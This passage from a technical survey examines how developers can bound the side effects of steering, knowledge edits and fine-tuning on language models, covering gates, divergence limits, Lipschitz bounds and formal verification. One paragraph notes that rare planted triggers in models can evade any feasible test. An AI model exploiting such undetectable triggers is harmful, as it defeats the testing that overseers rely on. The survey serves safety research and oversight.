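| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Qwen refused no harmless prompts before the intervention and 11 after it. The gate must have opened wrongly on at least about 11 prompts, and it may also have opened on others that the model still answered, perhaps differently. Counting refusals therefore gives only a lower limit on g, but the bound needs an upper limit.

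*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the best measurement on real traffic. Its gates are programs that screen a Claude model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous exchanges. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Some of those refusals may have been correct. A later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), first uses a test of the model's activations that takes little compute, then a more thorough classifier. In such a cascade, a false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but changes the answer only if the second stage agrees.

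An average rate of wrong openings can hide a group of users for whom the gate opens every time. A service with a rate of 0.38% could block every question from toxicologists, if those questions made up 0.38% of its traffic. The chance of a wrong opening during an answer also grows with the number of checks. Lee and colleagues' gate can open in the middle of an answer, and steering then continues until the end. If a gate checked every token and opened wrongly on 1 in 10,000, it would open wrongly during about 5% of 500-token answers.

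The bound also does not limit what happens after the gate opens correctly. For example, a model steered to refuse harmful requests might also become insulting when it refuses, and a developer would have to check for that with ordinary tests on harmful requests.

#### Gates that are seldom shut

Some interventions are gated but act so often that the gate gives no useful bound on side effects. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes *activation capping*, which keeps a chatbot from drifting into another persona. It measures how far the activations point in a direction associated with the default assistant. If the value falls below a threshold, it adds just enough of that direction to bring the value back to the threshold. Otherwise it changes nothing.

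The threshold is the 25th percentile of the values in 912,000 sample answers, many of them written in other personas. This is roughly the average for the default assistant's answers. If those answers are spread evenly around their average, about half fall below the threshold, so the cap alters a large part of ordinary use. Evidence that it does little damage therefore has to come from tests, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a minimal loss of capability on benchmarks.

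*GAPS* (2026) gives each neuron its own gate and steers the neuron only if its activation fits the undesired concept better than the desired one. With the same permitted loss of capability, this lowered a Gemma 3 model's rate of toxic answers from 6.52% to 0.48%, while a gate that only chose which tokens to steer lowered it to 3.52%. The finer gates make the intervention gentler, but the steered model is certain to agree with the original only while all the gates are shut. If each of 1,000 gates opened wrongly on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, all of them would be shut on just 0.004% of tokens, so the guarantee would almost never apply.

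#### Gated edits

A gate can also confine a knowledge edit to a single prompt. In *Stealth edits to large language models* by Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), a detector neuron responds only if the model's internal representation of the input is very close to its representation of the prompt whose answer is to be corrected. The neuron then adds a vector that produces the corrected answer.

The paper proves that a random prompt activates the detector with probability at most

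2^(−(1 + n)/2)

where n is the *intrinsic dimension* of the representations, which is higher the more widely they are spread out. The idea behind the proof is simple. If the detector responds to a share g of prompts, it responds to both of two random prompts with probability g². Two representations that are both close to the target are also fairly close to each other, so g² cannot exceed the probability c that two random prompts are that close. The bound is the square root of c, and the definition of n makes c equal to 2^(−(1 + n)). With n = 19 the bound is about 1 in 1,000, and with n = 39 it is about 1 in a million.

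Estimating n still requires sampled prompts. Suppose no two of 20,000 prompts are close enough to activate the same detector. Then at most one of them can activate any given detector, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7/20,000, or 0.024%, on the share of prompts that activate it. Testing the detector directly on those prompts would have given a similar figure, but the same sample can be reused for any edit chosen independently of it. The bound applies only to the kind of prompt sampled. Sutton and colleagues estimated n from Wikipedia text.

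The team made 1,000 edits from each of two datasets, one at a time, in three models. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt in the dataset activated the detector. The edited models still differed from the originals when the detector was inactive, because the method overwrites an existing neuron to make room for it. In later layers, losing that neuron caused most of the measured change in the models' text. The team's alternative is to insert a new block that outputs exactly zero when no detector is active.

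### Edits that preserve a sample of knowledge

Null-space editing also promises to leave other knowledge alone, but it has no gate. At the layer it edits, the model multiplies a weight matrix W by a vector k, called a key, that represents the subject of the text. *AlphaEdit* (2024) collects the keys of many facts worth keeping and looks for a change Δ with

Δk = 0 for every collected key k

so that (W + Δ)k = Wk. The set of directions in which such a change can act is the null space. If Δ meets the condition exactly, the layer's output is also unchanged for every key that is a weighted sum of the collected ones, which would cover many facts outside the sample.

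If the sample is varied enough, no edit can preserve all of it exactly. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that the keys of a real model typically extend at least slightly in every direction, so the only exact solution is Δ = 0, which means no edit. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions that the keys hardly use as if they were empty, and each edit slightly changes the knowledge it is supposed to preserve. After 2,000 edits that each cause a change of the same size, the total is about 45 times a single change if the changes point in random directions, and 2,000 times if they all point the same way.

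In a test on Llama 3 8B, the leakage grew over 2,000 successive edits and often exceeded that of MEMIT, an older method without the projection. BetaEdit adds a penalty for leakage and takes earlier edits into account, and it still worked after 10,000 edits. However, the penalty uses the same sample of keys, so BetaEdit preserves that sample better but gives no bound for an input whose key is unlike any in it.

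### Limiting how much the output can change

A developer can also limit the change in the answers themselves. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a second one that never had access to a certain copyrighted work. The mathematics works equally well with the original model in the second one's place. For one input x, the *maximum divergence* of the changed model from the original is

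D_max = max over y of ln [p₂(y | x) / p₁(y | x)]

If D_max is at most e, every single answer satisfies p₂(y | x) ≤ exp(e) · p₁(y | x). Adding up this inequality over all answers that show some behaviour gives

q₂ ≤ exp(e) · q₁

for every behaviour, with or without a name. With e = ln 2, no behaviour can become more than twice as likely on that input.

The inequality gives weaker protection against lost abilities. If the original model solves a problem 99% of the time, its 1% failure rate can at most double, so the changed model still succeeds at least 98% of the time. If the original succeeds only half the time, the failure rate could double to 100%. To protect such abilities, the developer also has to limit the divergence with p₁ and p₂ swapped.

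#### Why KL divergence is weaker for rare events

Developers more often use *KL divergence*, which averages the logarithm of the ratio over the changed model's answers instead of taking its maximum:

KL(p₂, p₁) = Σ p₂(y | x) · ln [p₂(y | x) / p₁(y | x)]

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly includes a penalty on KL divergence, measured in nats, and that this penalty keeps the trained model near its starting point. A developer may therefore already have a KL figure and be tempted to cite it as evidence that little has changed.

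To see what the figure allows, sort all answers into those that show a behaviour and those that don't. Merging answers into groups never increases KL divergence, so

q₂ · ln(q₂/q₁) + (1 − q₂) · ln[(1 − q₂)/(1 − q₁)] ≤ KL(p₂, p₁)

Solving for the largest possible q₂ gives the middle column below.

| Rate in the original | Highest rate with a KL of 0.02 nats | Highest rate with a maximum divergence of ln 2 |
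|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.6% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.29% | 0.0002% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15% | 0.0000002% |

A one-in-a-million behaviour can become almost 2,900 times as common without breaking the KL limit, because a rare event adds little to an average even if its own ratio is huge. The order of the two models also matters. If the developer measures KL(p₁, p₂), which averages over the original model's answers, the same behaviour can rise to about 2% at a value of 0.02 nats.

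Vyas and colleagues prove a version of their bound for KL divergence, assuming that the log-ratio is close to its average in all but a share δ of the changed model's answers. But this adds δ to the bound on q₂. To rule out an increase in a one-in-a-million behaviour, a tester would need to know that δ is below about one in a million, and estimating δ that precisely takes as many samples as looking for the behaviour itself.

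*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that a finite KL divergence strictly guarantees that outcomes impossible under the original model stay impossible. This is little help for language models, because they normally give every token a probability above zero. The same paper finds that limits on total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event, do much worse than limits on KL divergence. The bound for gated interventions is of this type. If a gate opens wrongly on 0.1% of inputs, the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour could rise to 0.1%.

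### Limits per token and averages over inputs

A small limit on the change per token can still allow a very large change in the whole answer, because the per-token ratios multiply. If no token becomes more than 1.01 times as likely, a 500-token answer can still become 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, times as likely. With the same limit on every token, that limit would have to be about 1.0014 to keep the answer from becoming more than twice as likely.

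*Anchored Decoding* by He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) is a working system with this kind of limit. It combines Llama 3.1 70B, which can recite copyrighted novels, with TinyComma, a small model trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, the system mixes the two models' probabilities so that the KL divergence from TinyComma stays within a budget, and any unused budget carries over to later tokens. The budgets add up to a limit on the divergence for the whole answer.

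The smallest budget they tried was 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens, or 20 nats in total. A budget of that size could raise the probability of a behaviour from 1 in 485 million to certainty. Copying is a more favourable case because a long passage is very improbable for a model that has never seen it. If TinyComma gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of 10%, the whole passage has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Limiting the maximum divergence to 20 nats would keep that probability below about 10⁻¹⁹¹, but limiting the KL divergence to 20 nats would still allow the system to recite the passage in about 4% of answers. Neither limit would help against harm that fits into a single word, such as a wrong "yes" to a question about mixing two medicines.

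A developer can enforce a tight limit on how much more likely any whole answer becomes by using a program that tracks the increase as the model writes. Suppose no answer may become more than twice as likely as in the original model, and the text so far is already 1.6 times as likely. The next token may then become at most 2/1.6 = 1.25 times as likely. The program lowers any probability above this cap and gives the surplus to tokens still below it. The caps add up to at least 1, so the surplus can always be placed. Because the program applies the caps to every token as it is written, the limit holds on every input, including inputs with a trigger that no tester has found.

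The bound applies only to the probabilities the program samples from. If the program always picks the most probable token, a tiny shift can swap the top two candidates and change the answer completely. The total also has to carry over from one turn to the next. Otherwise each answer could become twice as likely, and a conversation with ten answers could become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely.

#### An average over inputs

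Limits that a developer measures rather than enforces are usually averages over many inputs. Suppose the KL divergence of the changed model from the original averages 0.02 nats over expected use. On a class of inputs that makes up one in a million, the divergence could be as high as 0.02/0.000001 = 20,000 nats without raising the average above 0.02. With that much divergence, the changed model could be certain to give a particular 500-token answer even if the original gave each of its tokens a probability of only e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

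Even a much stricter limit on the average KL divergence would allow a rare trigger. With an average of 0.00001 nats, the divergence on this class could still be 10 nats, enough for a behaviour that the original model showed in 1 in 22,000 answers to become certain. A service with a billion requests a day would receive a thousand from this class.

### Bounds from the size of the change

It seems natural that a small enough change to a model should have small effects. *Lipschitz bounds* make this precise. A function f has a Lipschitz constant L if

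‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L · ‖a − b‖ for all a and b

so that it never stretches a difference by more than a factor of L. If steering adds a vector of length d at some layer, and the rest of the network has a constant of L, the final logits move by at most L · d. For a change Δ to a weight matrix, the layer's output moves by at most the norm of Δ (the most it can stretch any vector) times the length of the layer's input. The later layers then multiply this by their own constant.

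Limiting how much an intervention can change the logits also limits how far the model's output distribution can diverge from the original. A token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. If no logit changes by more than δ, the numerator grows by at most a factor of exp(δ) and the sum shrinks by at most the same factor, so the token becomes at most exp(2δ) times as likely. This bound holds for every input and can be established without sampling.

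It is difficult to keep the Lipschitz constant small without losing accuracy. The transformer's usual attention mechanism has no finite constant, so Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, had to redesign parts of the architecture. They then trained models with 145 million parameters while keeping the weights within limits. With a constant below 10, the model predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model of that size. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound on the constant rise to 10²⁶⁴.

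Even a Lipschitz constant of 10 would give only a weak guarantee. Suppose that the layers after the steering point change each logit by at most 10 times the size of the shift in activations, and that steering shifts the activations by 0.01. Then no logit moves by more than 0.1, and no token becomes more than exp(0.2) = 1.22 times as likely. Over 500 tokens, the bound allows a response to become exp(100), or about 10⁴³, times as likely. To guarantee that no response of this length becomes more than twice as likely, the shift would have to be no larger than 0.00007, which would probably be too small to have the intended effect.

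These bounds are loose because they multiply the worst case of every layer, as if some input hit the most sensitive direction each time. Real inputs don't seem to come close. In Newhouse and colleagues' model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴, the largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160. But an observation on a batch is a sample again, and it does not exclude an input that behaves worse. Calculating the exact constant is computationally hard. (Computer-checked proofs can give tighter limits for a restricted set of inputs.)

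### What the limits cost

A limit on unintended change usually limits the intended change too. Imagine an edit that should teach a model a new capital city, and suppose the original names that city in 1 of 10,000 answers. If no answer may become more than twice as likely, the edited model will name it in at most 2 of 10,000, and the edit has failed. The developer therefore has to lift the cap for questions about that capital, which requires a gate. With a cap everywhere else, the combined bound is

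q₂ ≤ exp(e) · q₁ + g

where g is the probability that the gate opens. For a behaviour with a rate of one in a million, a doubling adds one case per million, while a gate that opens wrongly on 1 in 1,000 inputs can add a thousand. Tightening the cap is then pointless until the gate is far more reliable.

Null-space editing has a similar conflict. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that the projection shrinks the update, so an edit can fail if its key points largely in the protected directions. Sutton and colleagues' detectors avoid this problem, but each of their edits is meant to change the answer to only one prompt, so a user who rewords the question may still get the old wrong answer.

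The easiest way to limit the side effects of steering may be to steer less strongly. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) derives that, for short steering vectors, the intended effect grows in proportion to the vector's length, while the loss of accuracy on general questions grows with the square of the length. Halving the length would then halve the benefit but reduce the loss to a quarter. This result concerns average performance, so rare side effects may not follow the same pattern.

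Running a limit also takes computing power. Anchored Decoding was only about 1.1 times slower than Llama alone, because TinyComma is small. To keep a changed model close to the original, a developer has to run both, and they are normally the same size. In He and colleagues' measurements, a method that ran the large model twice per token took twice as long. The screening programs in *Constitutional Classifiers* added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model.

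A model that stays close to the original also keeps its faults. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains a copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. Even a model that never saw the text in training will comply, so a model that stays close to it may comply too. Similarly, an intervention with no side effects would leave the rare harmful answers that Angell and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B just as frequent, unless it was meant to reduce them.

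## Proving that the changed model stays close to the original

A developer who has fine-tuned a model without a gate or a cap can still try to prove afterwards that it stays close to the original. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a network has a certain property for every input in a chosen region. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the task as

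ψ(f(x)) for all x in X

where f is the network, X the region and ψ the property. A *verifier*, the program that attempts the proof, looks for a counterexample, which is an input in X without the property. Showing that no counterexample exists proves the property.

The verifier can calculate with a whole range of values at once instead of trying the inputs one by one. If a neuron computes 3x + 1 and x is between 0 and 2, the result is between 1 and 7 for all infinitely many values of x.

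For a changed model, the property could be that no logit differs from the original's by more than δ. If this were proved for every context with δ = 0.0007, then by the exp(2δ) rule used with Lipschitz bounds, no 500-token answer could become more than about twice as likely. Like a cap on whole answers, this proof would cover every behaviour and every trigger.

### How hard verification is

Most results concern networks built from *ReLUs*, units that compute relu(x) = max(0, x). In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), verification is hard in this sense even for networks with one hidden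 layer and one output.

Comparing two networks is as hard as verifying one. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether the outputs of two ReLU networks ever differ by ε or more is NP-complete, so proving that they never do is coNP-complete. The proof reduces verifying one network to comparing two, so a fast method for comparing networks would also solve Katz's problem quickly. Even deciding whether two networks compute exactly the same function is coNP-complete when they have two or more hidden layers, although *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that an efficient algorithm exists for networks with one hidden layer.

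The problem can be even harder for transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that no algorithm can always decide whether there is any input that an idealised transformer encoder accepts. The problem becomes decidable with fixed-precision arithmetic, but some versions are NEXPTIME-hard. No algorithm can solve those versions quickly in every case, even if one exists that can do so for NP-complete problems.

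These theorems are about the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Yet *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 questions about aircraft collision-avoidance networks of this size, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Four verifiers also settled all 100 questions in a set built from logical formulas with up to 100 variables, of the kind used in Katz's proof.

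The theorems don't imply that a fine-tuned language model is easy to verify, either. The competition also drew on six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. Before the contest, the program that later won spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 questions about these classifiers and left 2,994 unresolved.

### Bound propagation

The leading verifiers work through the network layer by layer and calculate limits for every neuron. The simplest kind of limit is an interval. If a layer computes y = Wx + b and each input lies between l and u, the outputs lie between

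W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A positive weight gives its smallest result at the lower end of the input's range, and a negative weight at the upper end.

Intervals lose information about how values are related. Vorobyov and Ilyushin take two inputs between −1 and 1 and compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between −4 and 4. But x₂ cancels out, so the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2.

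These losses grow with a network's depth. To save memory, the same researchers replaced better limits with intervals in parts of several networks. The final limits barely changed in the shallowest network, but changed by up to 5.6 in a deeper one and up to 792 in the deepest.

A method called CROWN avoids much of this loss by expressing the limits as linear functions of the original input, so that x₂ can cancel. It still has to approximate each ReLU whose input could have either sign. If the input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the method uses the straight line

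relu(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

as an upper limit. For x between −1 and 1 this is (x + 1)/2, which allows a value of 0.5 at x = 0, where the true value is 0.

Because the limits are always on the safe side, the verifier never reports a false property as proved, apart from programming and rounding errors. If the limits are too loose, it can only return "unknown". A *complete* verifier then splits the problem, for instance into x < 0 and x ≥ 0. The ReLU is a straight line on each half, so it no longer needs an approximation. But every split can double the number of cases, so the worst case is exponential again. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) concludes that methods based on such limits work well in practice, even though they sometimes overestimate badly.

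### Tracking the difference between two models

A verifier could calculate limits on the outputs of the original and changed models separately, then subtract one model's limits from the other's. Suppose the original computes relu(x), the changed model computes relu(1.1x), and x lies between −1 and 1. The original's output is between 0 and 1, and the changed model's is between 0 and 1.1. From these intervals alone, the change could be from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1.1 − 0 = 1.1.

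*Differential verification* tracks the difference between the two models directly. Before the ReLUs, this difference is 1.1x − x = 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The two ReLUs always receive inputs of the same sign, so they both return 0 if x is negative and both return their input unchanged if x is positive. The difference after the ReLUs is therefore either 0 or 0.1x, and it lies between 0 and 0.1, a range 21 times narrower than the one from separate intervals.

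Separate intervals can't even prove that a network equals itself, since they would put relu(x) − relu(x) between −1 and 1. *ReluDiff* (2020), by Paulsen and colleagues, uses two identical networks as a first check of such methods. It pairs each neuron of one network with its counterpart in the other and works through both in step. If a is the original's activation before some layer and d is the difference accumulated so far, then changing the weights from W to W + Δ gives a new difference of

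(W + Δ)(a + d) − Wa = (W + Δ)d + Δa

The first term carries the old difference forward and the second adds the effect of the changed weights. If nothing has changed, d and Δ are both zero, and so is the result.

In a small worked example in *NeuroDiff* (2020), analyzing the two networks separately gives a range of −21.83 to 21.12 for the difference between their outputs, while ReluDiff gives a range of −3.11 to 2.56. NeuroDiff improves on ReluDiff by using finer approximations. According to the survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), DiffRNN extends the idea to networks that process sequences.

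In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) represent the difference as a *zonotope*, which writes each value as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables, so that terms can cancel, as x₂ does above. In eight of nine comparisons, their program was typically more than ten times as fast as earlier ones at proving that outputs stay within ε. On pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN, it was typically over 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, the leading general verifier.

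Tracking the difference between two classifiers did not help prove that they always choose the same class. Where two classes are almost tied in the original, even a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, so a small limit on the difference does not guarantee the same choice. Requiring agreement only where the original is confident enough worked better. Near-ties cause the same problem for a language model that always outputs its most probable token.

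A proved limit also lets a developer transfer earlier proofs. If no output moves by more than τ, a class that leads by more than 2τ in one network also wins in the other. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this to transfer robustness results from a pruned network to its original. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of the original's proof to verify a compressed copy. More of the proof carried over when compression rounded the weights than when it removed connections, but the overall speed was disappointing.

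### The size of verified networks

Eight teams took part in the 2025 neural network verification competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven took part in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The table gives its results on four sets of networks.

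| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Two sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The questions about VGGNet16 range from changes to a single pixel to slight changes to every pixel. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller, and their questions allow each colour value to change by only one step out of 255. Their designers had simplified them to two or three layers and replaced one standard operation. They had also removed the questions that simple methods could settle, so 123 of 200 understates how often a proof succeeds on such networks. Another program, ACT, reported proofs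 for all 200, but the set has hardly any known counterexamples, so it cannot be used to check whether those proofs are sound.

None of the networks in the competition generates text. Llama 3.1 8B has about 58 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and over 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers. In the new version of the competition's question format, a single question can cover properties of several networks, so organisers could in future ask for comparisons between an original and a changed model.

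The closest work on language models proves narrower statements. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether a finding about a model's inner workings on one input also holds for nearby inputs, using models up to the scale of GPT-2. Its bounds are looser because it approximates attention and normalisation. In BERT-tiny, a very small language model, the bounds for a ball of radius 0.002 around the input were too loose to distinguish two attention heads, but those for a region fitted to five paraphrases of a sentence were tight enough.

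*BlockCert* (2025) compares a transformer with a copy rebuilt block by block. If εᵢ is the error introduced by block i, and Lᵢ is the block's Lipschitz constant, the total error is at most

Σ εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ · … · L_last

If each of 32 blocks introduces an error of 0.001, the limit on the total error is 0.032 when no block amplifies differences in its input, but about 4.3 million when every block can double them. *BlockCert* measures some of these numbers on sample texts, so it claims no formal guarantee for all inputs of a real language model.

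Even a finished proof depends on the software that produced it. The competition's organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from the fourth-placed program. They also warn that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the running network rounds its numbers. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 stores a logit near 10 to the nearest 1/16, which is about 90 times the δ of 0.0007 in the earlier example. A proof about a network running in that format would have to account for the rounding.

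### Compact proofs

Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the algorithm that a network's weights implement. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, uses such an explanation to shorten a proof. The team trained transformers with a single attention layer to output the largest of K numbers, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

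The simplest proof runs the model on every input. With 64 possible numbers and inputs of K = 4 numbers, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million, and each additional number in the input multiplies the work by 64. If the model attends most to the largest number and copies it, a proof could instead check that each number attracts more attention than every smaller one, which takes about 2,000 comparisons, and that the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this method as a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case limit on performance. The limit should be as tight as possible for as little computation as possible.

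Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that a better understanding of the model gives shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations give tighter limits. But a short proof has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. Real weights contain small deviations without any apparent pattern, and a proof has to cover the case where they all add up in the harmful direction. A hundred random deviations of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. Gross and colleagues call the accumulation of such errors a key obstacle. They suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case, but this would give up the advantage over sampling that matters most for rare side effects.

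The team also could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about copying, and the models lacked two standard components of language models. Applying the method to a changed model would require a faithful explanation of what the intervention did to the network, and a developer who had that explanation would already know a good deal about the intervention's side effects.

### What the proof would have to state

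Even with enough computing power to run both models on every context, a developer would still have to state which property to check. Teuber and colleagues think the problem of specifying what a network should do is at most partly solved. They recommend checking that the network is equivalent to an older one, because that property is comparatively easy to write down.

An intervention is supposed to change some of the model's outputs, so full equivalence to the original is the wrong property to verify. Suppose an edit makes the model treat another city, rather than Tirana, as the capital of Albania. The answer to "What is the capital of Albania?" should change. It is less clear whether the model should also place the parliament in the new city, or write a different travel guide to Tirana. Someone has to specify what should change for every possible text before a verifier can check that nothing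 else has.

"Harmful" has no agreed formal definition for text. A language model can be used as a judge, and because the judge is also a network, a verifier could in principle analyse it together with the changed model and prove that the judge never flags the changed model's answers. The proof would cover only the judge's verdicts, which can be wrong. An answer that persuades a reader to skip a necessary treatment would pass if the judge classified it as harmless.

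The developer also has to choose the region of inputs. For images, small changes to the pixels form a natural region, but a word cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. In the competition's questions about sentence classifiers, a language model therefore turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the region is the smallest box that contains the numbers for a set of rewordings. The box can include points that no sentence produces, so some of the 662 counterexamples may not correspond to any text. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

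If the region includes all possible contexts, the developer doesn't have to choose which ones to cover, but a single odd difference on gibberish would make the property false. Expected use is a probability distribution over contexts with no clear cutoff, so a developer who restricts the region to it must decide which rare contexts to include. The dangerous ones may be among those left out.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

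Some researchers want to build AI systems around proofs from the start. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes giving a system a quantitative safety guarantee based on a *world model*, a *safety specification* and a verifier. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The guarantee may be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification.

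The best argument for seeking a proof is that testing fails where a missed side effect would do the most harm. Even if every sampled output looks fine, no realistic number of samples can rule out a rare trigger for harmful behavior, and cryptographers have proved that for some models no feasible test will find a planted one. A proof would cover triggers that nobody has imagined. Anyone writing one would also have to state their assumptions, so critics could find mistakes in them, whereas testers often assume without saying so that real use resembles their test prompts.

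A guarantee can also come from verifying a small program outside the language model, instead of analysing the model's billions of weights. Suppose the library's assistant can send commands to the loan database, and a small conventional program blocks every deletion that a librarian has not approved. Engineers can verify that program with established methods. The assistant then cannot delete a record through that route without approval, however an intervention has changed the language model. Dalrymple and colleagues require a model of the world only detailed enough for the specification and the setting, with cautious overestimates where possible.

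Verifiers may also take less work to write. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, took two months of work with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

A sceptic can accept the database example but object that it leaves out most of what people fear from a language model. Blocking deletions does nothing to prevent bad medical advice, for example. To rule that out, the world model would have to predict what readers do after reading any possible answer, and nobody knows how to write such a model. Cautiously overestimating the possible harm does not solve this. Almost any useful text could harm some reader, so a specification strict enough to exclude every such case would block nearly everything the assistant writes.

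The sceptic's other objection is that a proof says nothing about errors in its own assumptions:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm and the world model is right) + P(the world model is wrong)

Even if the proof limits the first term to 1 in a billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the world model omits something relevant keeps the total limit at about 1 in 1,000. Estimating that chance requires tests and experience, so the limits of sampling apply again. A defender can answer that a written world model improves as people find its errors, and that the same kinds of error also affect tests.

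Both sides can agree on the mathematics and on the value of the database program. They disagree about whether anyone can write a world model and a specification that cover the real dangers of open-ended text and still allow a useful system. This is clearly possible for database commands, but for free conversation the sceptics currently have the stronger argument, because the largest proofs concern image classifiers and none of the verified properties describes how a text affects its reader. A specification for free text would be strong evidence against the sceptics if people tried hard to find harmful answers that it permits and failed.

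## Wording and judging a claim of no side effects

A developer who can't prove that a changed model stays close to the original can still make a weaker claim, as long as the wording matches the evidence. The table lists five claims, starting with the weakest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| We found no side effects | A description of the search and the share of planted side effects it found | Everything the search would miss |
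| A named behaviour is rarer than a stated limit on a named input distribution | A random sample from that distribution and the judge's error rates | Other behaviours, other inputs, and whether the rate went up |
| A named behaviour is at most a set margin more common than in the original | Random samples from both models and a margin chosen beforehand | Other behaviours and other inputs |
| The design keeps every change below a limit | A cap or gate, with a measured rate of wrong openings for a gate | Changes below the limit, and what happens when a gate opens correctly |
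| A property holds for every input in a region | A proof from a reliable verifier | Inputs outside the region, and effects that the property does not describe |

The order reflects how much each claim rules out within its own scope, not how useful it is. A library learns less about its assistant from a proof about tiny changes to one sentence than from 30,000 answers to real questions. An equivalence claim also can't replace a limit on how often a behavior occurs, because a changed model that insults 5% of its users will pass the equivalence test if the original model did the same.

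None of the five claims supports the unqualified phrases "no side effects", "otherwise unchanged" or "fully preserves the model's abilities". Even a proof covers only one region and one property. "No significant change" may only mean that the test was too small to detect one. "Extensively tested" describes the amount of testing but not the results.

Engineers in safety-critical industries state the limits of a claim as part of the claim. They write a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer has to explain what counts as acceptable and specify the context. A finding about side effects would be one step in such an argument, and a critic could ask whether its evidence comes from the same context.

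### A complete statement and a careless one

To judge a claim of no side effects, a reader needs to know the intervention and its settings, the behaviours judged, the inputs, the number of samples, the judge's errors, how well the search found planted effects in tests, the result, and the conditions that would void the claim. Pope and colleagues supply most of these for their three changed models. The language model they used to decide whether a description matched a planted persona agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. A developer has to add the conditions that would void the claim, because a model in use keeps changing.

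Suppose the library from the earlier example steers its assistant towards shorter answers and announces, "We tested the update on 60,000 answers. We found no rudeness and no significant change in accuracy, so the update has no side effects." The table compares this announcement with a complete statement about the same invented tests.

| Part | Careless version | Complete version |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention and settings | Steering towards shorter answers | Vector "concise", version 3, at layer 16 with strength 4; temperature 0.7; system prompt of 1 June |
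| Behaviours judged | Rudeness and accuracy | Insulting answers; wrong facts about hours, loans or fees; an open-ended search for other differences |
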